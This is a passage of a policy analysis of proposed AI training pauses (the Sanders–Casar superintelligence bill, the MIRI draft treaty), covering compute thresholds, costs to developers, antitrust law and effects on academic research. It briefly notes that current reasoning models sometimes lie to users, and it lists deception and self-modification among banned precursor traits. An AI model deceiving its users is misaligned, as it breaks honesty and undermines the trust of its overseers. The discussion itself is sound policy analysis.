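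The early definition would have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people at nearly everything, while the later definition covers only systems more capable than that. If intellectual work were divided into 100 domains, a system might be better than people in 40, equally good in 40 and worse in 20. Many researchers would call this system AGI. The early definition would ban it because it matches or exceeds human performance in 80 domains, which is surely a broad range. The later definition would not, because the system exceeds human performance in only 40 domains, which is fewer than most.

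Neither version specifies which humans a system would be compared with. A system that writes better contracts than the average adult may write worse ones than an experienced lawyer. The ban could cover existing models if the standard is the average adult, but it may not apply to any model for years if the standard is the best expert in each field.

A second definition, for systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, also became narrower. The early summary included disempowerment by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, but the press release mentions only overthrowing it. Overthrowing a government is considerably harder than undermining one, which can be done with propaganda that cheap models already write.

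Most developers would probably have more to fear from the third part of the bill. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes parts of the text. The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

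Reason, a libertarian magazine, has little sympathy for new federal departments, but its main objection rests on the sponsors' press release. In it, the sponsors write that today's models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would outlaw models that the largest developers now use. The list would also undo much of the narrowing of the main definition, since a system could fall well short of superintelligence and still be good at AI research.

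Roll Call reports that Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology. Under the early summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect companies to repair systems with those capabilities rather than scrap them. But a company repairing its model would still possess it, and the sponsors' summaries do not explain how the two provisions fit together.

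The trait test could cover much smaller systems than the pause would. As Reason quotes it, the provision sets no minimum size, so it could apply to systems trained with far less than $10^{25}$ FLOP. If doctoral students wrote software that designs machine-learning experiments, runs them and chooses the next ones, a prosecutor could argue that it has the first trait because it automates part of AI research. Deception is an even broader category. Scher and colleagues note that current models, especially those trained to reason step by step, sometimes lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Anyone who downloads such a model arguably possesses a forbidden system.

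Neither the early summary nor the press release mentions an exemption for universities, small companies or safety research. Both apply the ban to any "person or entity". Safety researchers would especially need an exemption, because they deliberately build deceptive models to learn how to detect them. The new department could perhaps create exemptions through its rules, but until it did, researchers would have to rely on prosecutors not to charge them.

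Under Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* as forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so a developer who suspected that a model could hack computers and released it without testing might count as reckless.

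These penalties fall more evenly on large and small developers than a fine would. A $10 million fine would ruin most start-ups and hardly matter to Google, but 20 years in prison would be equally severe for an engineer at either. Large companies can still pay for lawyers and tests to find out what is legal. A small developer that can't afford them may abandon projects that would have been legal.

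The ban on possession and funding extends the risk to people who train nothing, such as investors and perhaps cloud companies that store a customer's model. The ban on deployment covers use inside the developer's own company, where recursive self-improvement would take place. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets such self-improvement.

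The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the bill as a whole little chance of becoming law soon in a Congress controlled by Republicans. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republican votes. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but that text mentions recursive self-improvement only once, Reason notes, and never defines it. If the skinny bill simply borrowed the first trait, it would drop the pause on large runs and keep the part that could restrict the doctoral students.

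### The same lines in laws that do not stop anyone

Lawmakers also use thresholds to decide whom to supervise. These rules are less restrictive than a pause, since a developer above the threshold must test and report but may continue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Sanders–Casar bill in the United States would use the same threshold to impose a pause.

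California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, has two tiers. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP must publish certain information about them. Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework. A start-up that raised enough money for a frontier training run would therefore have lighter duties than OpenAI until its annual revenue passed $500 million. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a similar transparency law for companies with revenue of around $100 million or annual spending of around $1 billion on research or capital projects.

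Applied to the four example runs, the rules give quite different results:

| Training run | FLOP | Rough cost | MIRI draft | Sanders–Casar pause | EU systemic-risk duties | California's frontier duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | $1,300 | Free | Free | No | No |
| 7 billion parameters | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | $190,000 | Permit and monitoring | Free | No | No |
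| 70 billion parameters | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $14 million | Banned | Free | No | No |
| Frontier run | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | $670 million | Banned | Paused | Yes | Yes, and more above $500 million in revenue |

The pause column omits the bill's list of traits, which could apply to a model in any row. All four rules cover the frontier run, so the largest developers would be restricted or supervised under any of them. The rules differ on the two middle runs, which are the ones smaller rivals can afford, so the choice of threshold matters most to companies that seldom appear in the debate about it.

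A revenue threshold works less well in a moratorium than in an oversight law. Exempting a start-up from writing a report saves it some money and does little harm, but a start-up exempt from a ban on dangerous training could do the very training the ban was meant to prevent, perhaps with money from a company that is not exempt. Neither the MIRI draft nor the Sanders–Casar pause sets its threshold by revenue.

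### Why a fixed number catches more people each year

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI, argues that a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP will eventually cover start-ups. This is one of his central objections to an oversight bill that Anthropic drafted and that leaked in October 2026.

The arithmetic supports him. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP already costs only about $22 million, which a well-funded start-up can pay. If the price of computing fell by a third each year, the same run would cost about $6.7 million after three years and $3 million after five. A company that can spend $5 million on a run today would then reach the threshold in the fourth year on the same budget, or in the second if it also doubled its budget every year.

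The MIRI draft's chip limit would tighten in the same way, without any change to the text of the law. At that rate of decline, the price of hardware equivalent to 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $66,000 in five years, and many more offices and laboratories could afford enough to exceed the limit.

Lawmakers could answer Sacks by raising the threshold regularly or adding a revenue test. The European Commission can already adjust the AI Act's threshold as technology changes. Whether raising it is wise depends on its purpose. If the threshold is meant to identify the few companies at the frontier, it should rise as their training runs grow.

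But if the threshold is there to keep everyone below a certain level of capability, it has to fall as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result drops to a third each year, a limit that starts at $L_0$ must after $t$ years be

$$L_t = \frac{L_0}{3^t}$$

to hold capability constant. After three years it has to be 27 times lower. Starting from the $10^{24}$ FLOP in the MIRI draft, and with today's prices for computing, the limit would develop as follows:

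| Years | Limit in FLOP | Cost of a run at the limit | Example runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.2 million | 70 billion parameters, frontier |
| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | $750,000 | The same |
| 3 | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ | $83,000 | Also 7 billion parameters |
| 5 | $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ | $9,200 | The same |
| 7 | $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ | $1,000 | All four |

In year five, the ban would start below the draft's current permit threshold. In year seven, it would cover the student's $1,300 run. Cheaper computing would make this worse for small developers. If prices also fell by a third each year, a run at the limit would cost about $25,000 after three years instead of $83,000.

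The trend probably would not continue so neatly. Some improvements help large models more than small ones, and a pause would slow the search for better methods because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large runs. The last rows of the table are best read as a warning about what happens if efficiency keeps improving. If a $1,000 run could produce a dangerous model, no limit on training would be enforceable.

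A low limit also doesn't need to fall at once, provided that models trained at the limit are still harmless. Assume that the danger begins at what $10^{27}$ FLOP can achieve with today's algorithms. With a threefold gain each year, developers who stay under a limit of $10^{24}$ would need about 6.3 years to reach that level. Under a limit of $10^{25}$ they would need only about 4.2. Each factor of ten is worth

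$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

On these assumptions, the stricter limit in the MIRI draft gains two more years than the one in the Sanders–Casar pause. It does so by banning runs that cost between roughly $2 million and $22 million. Smaller developers do many of their important runs in that range, while the largest developers do few. The extra two years may well be worth it if the danger is real, but smaller developers would bear most of the burden, while any benefit would go to everybody.

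Once that time has run out, the authorities could lower the limit, which would forbid ever-smaller training runs. They could instead try to stop algorithms from improving, but that would mean restricting research that someone can do with a laptop and a few rented chips. The largest developers would have lost their frontier runs on the first day of the moratorium, so either choice would mainly burden people who had escaped restriction until then.

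## Would the largest developers lose or gain from a pause?

All the written proposals for a moratorium would stop the largest developers from training their next frontier models, but some of the loudest objections come from smaller rivals, who expect the leaders to gain an advantage. A company that can't train its next model loses money, but it may still end up in a stronger position if its competitors lose more.

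### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up in 2026

No government has yet halted frontier training, so the closest evidence comes from companies that delayed their own work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training by at least six weeks. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and limited its own use of one model until it had done more tests. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

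Anthropic kept selling its existing models, including two released on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the delay. Amodei expects the company's smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, so the next model should arrive less than six weeks late if pre-training begins in January.

Anthropic also benefited from the six-week pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal. Stolen weights could erase Anthropic's lead much faster than a six-week delay, so some of this work would have made commercial sense even without a pause.

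OpenAI interrupted its work after incidents. Axios reported that it suspended some post-training of its latest models for two weeks in August, a month before it delayed training its most powerful models. On 28 September it halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting the rollout probably cost OpenAI revenue sooner than Anthropic's delay cost Anthropic, because OpenAI's model was nearly ready to sell, while customers would not have seen the results of Anthropic's training run for months.

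Little is known about how much money these decisions cost. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figure there. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. On 30 November, the day it announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

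Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of a pause this was. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training some models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another pointed out that moving so many researchers away from capabilities is expensive in itself. A third thought that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if they saw the original training schedule and were free to publish what they found.

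### Customers, chips and investors

Even a six-week delay can be expensive, because a frontier model earns much of its premium while it is the best on the market. Suppose a new model would have led for three months before a competitor overtook it. If the company releases it six weeks late and the competitor doesn't wait, the lead lasts half as long. If the competitor also waits six weeks, the company still gets its three months, just later. This is why the heads of the leading companies care so much whether the others slow down too.

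The number of customers who would leave is less certain. Rojas notes that business customers plan around predictable release dates, and that OpenAI and Google have continued to release frequent updates. But Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, so they would hardly notice a delay.

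The same article somewhat weakens her point by citing an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The index shows that the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from business customers. If these businesses are also the ones that most want the newest model, a developer could keep nearly all its customers and still lose a good deal of its income.

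Chips lose value with age whether or not anyone uses them. If a company buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, the chips lose $2 billion of value a year, so leaving all of them idle for six weeks would waste about $230 million. A company that rents its chips under a long contract would also lose money, because it must pay the rent even when the chips are idle.

A pause in training would rarely leave all of a developer's chips idle, because the developer could use them to answer customers' requests or do safety research. Final training runs take up only a small part of research computing, so if only those runs were banned, developers could still legally use most of their hardware. A freeze on building data centres would even benefit companies that already have them.

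Investors would suffer most from a long pause. If a pause delays all of a company's future profits by $d$ years but otherwise leaves them unchanged, the company loses this fraction of its value:

$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^d}$$

where $r$ is the annual return that investors require. At 15%, a six-week delay costs 1.6% of the company's value, a one-year delay 13% and a twenty-year delay 94%. These figures leave out the possibility that a rival uses the time to take the company's customers, which for a short pause is probably the greater danger.

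The companies also depend on investors for cash. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic lost a total of $10 billion to $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and that OpenAI will lose about $14 billion in 2026. A company losing this much could be in trouble if investors came to expect a pause of many years.

In the shorter term, however, a pause might improve a large developer's accounts. Mikhailov argues that training new models costs billions, that selling existing ones brings in more money, and that this matters to companies preparing to list their shares. A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $30 billion might spend $15 billion on serving customers and $20 billion on developing new models, losing $5 billion. If a pause let it cut development spending to $8 billion, it would make a profit of $7 billion.

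The company gains from a pause only if it keeps enough of its revenue. If serving costs fall in line with sales, it loses 50 cents of profit for every dollar of revenue that goes to a competitor, so losing $24 billion in sales would wipe out the $12 billion in savings. A loss that large is unlikely in a year when every developer pauses, but much more likely if a competitor keeps improving its models. The company would also have to cut spending that may be difficult to restart.

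### Staff who can leave

Unlike chips, researchers can leave a paused company for a competitor. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post written well before the 2026 pauses, argues that the people who improve a company's models have the most reason to resent a pause and the most power to resist it. They have high status, long-standing connections and knowledge that rivals want. If a pause leaves them with nothing to do, they may join a company that hasn't paused and speed up its work. A company that expects this has a strong incentive never to pause.

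One commenter points out that employees who receive part of their pay as a claim on future profits would also lose money in a pause, because the company would stop the work that was supposed to produce those profits. He proposes paying them mainly in money that keeps its value, and another commenter suggests that companies buy back shares. The post recommends early warning of a pause, other projects for employees, and if necessary several years of paid leave.

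The largest developers could easily afford to put their researchers on paid leave. If 100 researchers each earned $1 million a year, their leave would cost $100 million a year, about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. But an ambitious researcher might not want to spend two years on leave while former colleagues built the most important technology of their lifetimes elsewhere.

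The post's writer admits to knowing almost nothing about how these companies work internally, so the argument is mostly a guess about how people would behave. A commenter was less worried, writing that software companies reorganise all the time. Many employees would hardly have to change what they do, since someone who keeps the servers running doesn't much care what runs on them. Anthropic has now tried such a reorganisation with more than 100 people, but it is too early to know how many will stay.

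A legal pause would reduce this problem because researchers would have fewer places to go. If every American developer had to stop, a researcher who quit would have to leave the country or the field. Investors in the leading companies would welcome that, but researchers would lose their strongest source of bargaining power.

### A follower six months behind

WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report from September 2026, presents the case that a pause would help the leaders. In it, David Bellamy argues that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

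Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), fears that smaller companies locked out of the market would have to sell themselves to a leader or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, says a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies that already have the most computing power, capital and distribution. Perplexity, an AI company in San Francisco, is sceptical whenever a company "asks to be regulated in a way that protects its market position". Cohere and Perplexity are rivals of the leaders, and all three views are predictions rather than data.

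The prediction is right for some kinds of pause and wrong for others. To see why, measure a model's capability by when the leader reached it. The leader's model today is at 0, and Bellamy's institute is at −6, the level the leader reached six months ago. Assume that a company that may train freely gains one month of capability per month, which was the leader's speed before the pause. After a one-year pause, the two would stand as follows:

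| What the rule stops | Leader | Follower | Follower's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no pause) | +12 | +6 | Six months behind |
| All training | 0 | −6 | Six months behind |
| Training beyond today's frontier | 0 | 0 | Level after six months |
| Only the leader's training | 0 | +6 | Six months ahead |
| New training above −9, with existing models exempt | 0 | −6 | Six months behind, with no way to catch up |

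In the last row, both companies have already passed the limit. They can keep their models, but neither can train a better one. A third company at −18 could partly catch up, reaching −9 after nine months before having to stop.

If the follower is no faster than the leader, it stays six months behind with either a full freeze or no pause, which seems to contradict Bellamy. But a freeze would also stop the follower from matching today's best model. If nobody paused, a customer who needs a model that good could buy one from the follower in six months. In a freeze, that customer would have to stay with the leader for the whole year and pay the leader's price.

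How much this matters depends on how many such customers there are. If Mikhailov is right that most businesses are content with older models, the follower can compete for them now and could still do so during a freeze. The leaders would be safest at the top of the market, where customers need the best model and most of the money may be.

Actual proposals fall in different rows of the table. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI remains under human control. That would be close to a full freeze, and it would affect Bellamy's institute only if the Emirates joined or had to comply.

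The 2023 open letter proposed a six-month limit on AI capabilities at the level of GPT-4, then the frontier. That would have been just enough time for a company in the institute's position to catch up. OpenAI's cap would also set a limit, though its level is unknown. Amodei's preferred rule would have a similar effect, but the limit would depend on each company's safeguards.

Anthropic's own delay fits the row where only the leader stops. A six-week delay (about 1.4 months) would leave a rival that started six months behind about 4.6 months behind, or slightly more because Anthropic's smaller experiments would recover some of the time. The MIRI draft, which exempts existing models from its low limit, fits the last row.

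The Sanders–Casar pause would work much the same way, with a higher limit. But the bill's ban on possessing systems with dangerous traits could take existing models away from the leading developers. If prosecutors enforced that ban strictly, those developers would lose the advantage from grandfathering shown in the table.

Amodei's waiting period lies between these cases, because it would slow the leader without stopping it. If the leader ran at half speed and the follower at full speed, both would reach +6 after a year. The follower would probably fall just short, because the law would also apply to companies near the frontier and would slow it shortly before it caught up.

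The assumed speed is high for a follower. If the follower closed only half a month of the gap each month, it would need the whole year to reach a ceiling set at today's frontier. At that rate, if only the leader stopped, the two would be tied at the end of the year. Followers usually have fewer chips, and they learn from leaders' published research and sometimes from their models' outputs, so they might slow down once there was nothing new to copy. But they could also hire researchers whose employers had paused.

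A follower could also match the leader's models and still be the weaker company. During a year under a ceiling, the leader could improve its algorithms and buy more chips than the follower, and it might pull ahead again within weeks of the ceiling being lifted. Frosst's worry about computing power, capital and distribution would therefore still apply even under the kind of pause that is best for followers.

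### Can a company profit from rules it has to obey?

Many opponents of a slowdown suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler showed how small, organised groups can obtain favourable laws by lobbying the right legislators, as a short history by the R Street Institute, a think tank, explains. Another economist, Bruce Yandle, added that such groups often have sincere allies. Baptists who campaign against Sunday alcohol sales, for example, help the bootleggers who profit from a ban. Amodei's critics compare him to the bootleggers, though he would presumably say that his concerns are sincere.

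The usual mechanism is raising rivals' costs. Suppose a compulsory audit costs every AI company $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a leader with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for a challenger with $100 million. The challenger leaves the market, and $80 million of its sales go to the leader. If the leader keeps 40% of these sales as profit, it earns an extra $32 million and, after paying for the audit, is $12 million better off than before.

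Townhall makes this argument about Amodei's proposals. It adds that liability costs, unlike audit costs, grow with what a product does, so Anthropic would have to pay its share. As a precedent, it cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the situation to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell generic drugs.

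In September, Townhall complained that Amodei had said nothing about product liability. He has since partly addressed this. According to UA.News, his November proposal would leave companies liable for damage even if they had complied with the rules, and states could impose stricter standards than the federal government.

The mechanism also depends on whether the challenger has to pay. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that David Sacks accused the company in October 2025 of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. If the audit applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the challenger in the example would pay nothing and stay in business, and the leader would be $20 million worse off.

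A rival just above the threshold would still be at a disadvantage. With revenue of $500 million, it would spend 4% of that on the audit, 40 times the leader's share. Townhall raises concerns about an approval process based on model size, which could have a similar effect. A start-up could train small models without approval, but would need it when it tried to challenge the leaders.

None of this establishes capture. Safety rules, including good ones, often raise costs for small companies. To prove capture, critics would have to show that the industry's influence produced a rule that is worse for the public. An audit requirement that put one start-up out of business but prevented a serious cyberattack would not qualify, even if Anthropic had lobbied for it and made $12 million from it.

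The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the AI debate fits the usual pattern of regulatory capture. UA.News summarises his view that capture usually happens over years and mostly behind closed doors, while politicians and companies are arguing about AI rules in public and much of the public distrusts the industry. This is a good answer to the claim that Amodei's essays are themselves a kind of capture, because someone who wanted a quiet favour from a regulator would be unlikely to publish 4,000 words about it and invite Sacks to respond.

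But some of the lobbying has been private. Anthropic's draft oversight bill became public only through the leak in October, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, found that senators had tried to put such an exemption into a defense bill. Amodei would leave the exact capability thresholds to a regulator. If Tabarrok is right about how capture works, the risk of capture will be greatest a few years after the law passes, when newspapers have lost interest but the companies' experts still attend the regulator's meetings.

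### Why the leaders can't simply agree to stop

The leading developers would lose least if they all stopped together. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreeing to do so could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. A promise not to develop or release new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

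A company that pauses by itself runs little antitrust risk, because it has agreed to nothing. A pause that Congress requires would also be fairly safe, since obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. The difficult cases are in between, such as a scheme Felstead discusses in which each company hires the same auditor, who tests its models and tells it to pause if they are dangerous. He thinks this would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test could still keep another company's product off the market.

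The features that make a pause credible also make it risky under antitrust law. Companies need firm commitments, ways to check on one another and penalties for cheating, and all of these are evidence of an agreement. A defence based on safety might not help. When engineers banned competitive bidding, partly because cheap engineering could endanger the public, the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out.

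Amodei therefore wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI did not think companies needed one. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said it had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several antitrust experts agreed with OpenAI and cited official guidance that lets companies share information about cybersecurity. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI only wants to exchange safety research, but an agreement about how fast each company may improve its models goes much further.

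Officials in Washington reacted badly to the request. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, the regulations would keep challengers out and the exemption would let incumbents stop competing. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration had criticized the bid.

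Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused just as firmly at a hearing on 30 September. "No to the antitrust exemption," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He also objected to companies writing their own rules. He would instead make companies liable for damage done by agents they designed recklessly, and users liable for deploying agents recklessly. That would put the cost on whoever caused the harm. Companies could still train at full speed, including careless ones that hadn't yet harmed anyone.

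Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal agreement among competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown on 12 September and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed the same day. They claim that subscribers would get less for their money because the models would improve more slowly than under competition. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

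The plaintiffs object to a private arrangement between the companies, not to the companies asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The engineers lost in the Supreme Court on essentially this point.

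The weaker part of the plaintiffs' case is probably the claim that the companies made an agreement. Altman wrote that he agreed the companies needed to pace the frontier, but he could agree with the essay without promising its author anything. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if they could show that the companies had settled on a speed or had held back models because the others did. Anthropic described its November delay as its own decision, which is also the safest description legally.

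Damages would also be hard to calculate, because a court would have to put a price on improvements that never happened. Suppose the slowdown made a subscription worth 50 cents less a month to each of ten million people. The loss would be $60 million a year, which antitrust law would triple to $180 million. The leaders could easily pay that. A ruling that barred them from coordinating any slowdown would hurt them far more, at least if they meant what they said in September.

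The case has so far dealt with procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, a private alternative to court, and that the plaintiffs opposed this in October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate. That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

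Without a waiver or a law from Congress, a company that wants to slow down at little legal risk has to do so alone, which is the only case in the table where the follower overtakes it.

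## What would a pause do to academics, independent researchers and open-weight developers?

Most people who study or build AI outside the largest developers could not train a model large enough for a pause to forbid. Whether a pause would harm them depends on what else the law restricts, and some written proposals restrict much more than the training of large models.

### Four chips per researcher

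Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, identified 5,889 papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, among nearly 35,000 papers from eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only about one in six of the foundation model papers gave the number of GPUs used, the chips that do most AI calculations, and the median among those was four. The real figure may be somewhat higher, since many researchers who answered a survey had used more chips than they reported in their papers. But Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a separate survey from 2024 in which a typical academic could also use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

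The projects in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted a median of 123 days, and the most common chip in the papers was Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. Four of them running day and night for the whole project, at 25% utilisation, would perform

$$4 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.25 \times 123 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

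This is a third of the compute that needs a permit under the MIRI draft and about 1/3,000 of the amount covered by the Sanders–Casar pause. Four H100s would just reach the permit threshold, but only if the researchers spent all four months on a single training run, which hardly anyone does.

Companies have far more computing power than academics, and the gap is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7 times a year, against 1.9 times for those of governments and universities. At these rates, the ratio between them doubles every two years. The largest public machine in early 2025, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, and it belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory, so few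 academics will ever use it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI estimates in a policy brief that companies have over 1,000 times more computing power than universities.

Academics cope by studying models that someone else has trained. Only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified were mainly about pre-training, and researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most. Researchers can retrain an open-weight model or examine its inner workings, but companies that rent out access to their models rarely allow either. Developers also disclose the least about the best models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

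More chips wouldn't solve all of this. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more-cited work, but a 2026 study of papers on language processing is titled *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked American AI researchers what held them back for *Resource Democratization*, and the answers went against the popular belief that computing power is the main barrier. A pause that let academics keep their four chips each, and choose how to use them, might therefore leave them much of what they need.

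### Important ideas can be cheap

Small groups matter to anyone planning a long pause because a better training method can undo the effect of a limit on computing power, and inventing one doesn't always take much hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, July 2025), a workshop paper, estimates how much it takes. Barnett listed 36 techniques used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open-weight models. For each technique, he added up the FLOP used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and worked out how fast the hardware was. He left a figure out when that paper gave too little information.

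He then asked how many of these techniques researchers could have developed under a cap. About half would have been possible with no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took almost no computing to develop, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and can be tested without training a whole model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware for a short time. The developers of ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

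The most striking example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors ran their experiments on one machine with eight chips and used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. That much computing would cost about $90 at the prices used earlier, and an academic with four A100s could repeat it in a day and a half. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

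Barnett's figures may be too low because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at a larger scale and everything that closed companies invented but never published. But researchers under a cap would waste less, so they might have developed more than half of the techniques. The study also covers only pre-training, while much recent progress has come from elsewhere.

Developing new techniques is also taking more compute. Among compute-intensive techniques, the FLOP used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and hardware speed by about 2.1. If this continued until 2028, the median such technique would take $10^{24}$ FLOP and the median hardware would match about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress noticeably. But Barnett concludes that, at present, compute caps are unlikely to slow it dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

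### Research that could become illegal

Article VIII of the MIRI draft treaty, for example, would restrict research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training outside monitored facilities, designing more efficient AI chips, and improving how they are manufactured. A division of the treaty's technical body would classify this research as either "controlled" or "prohibited". Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

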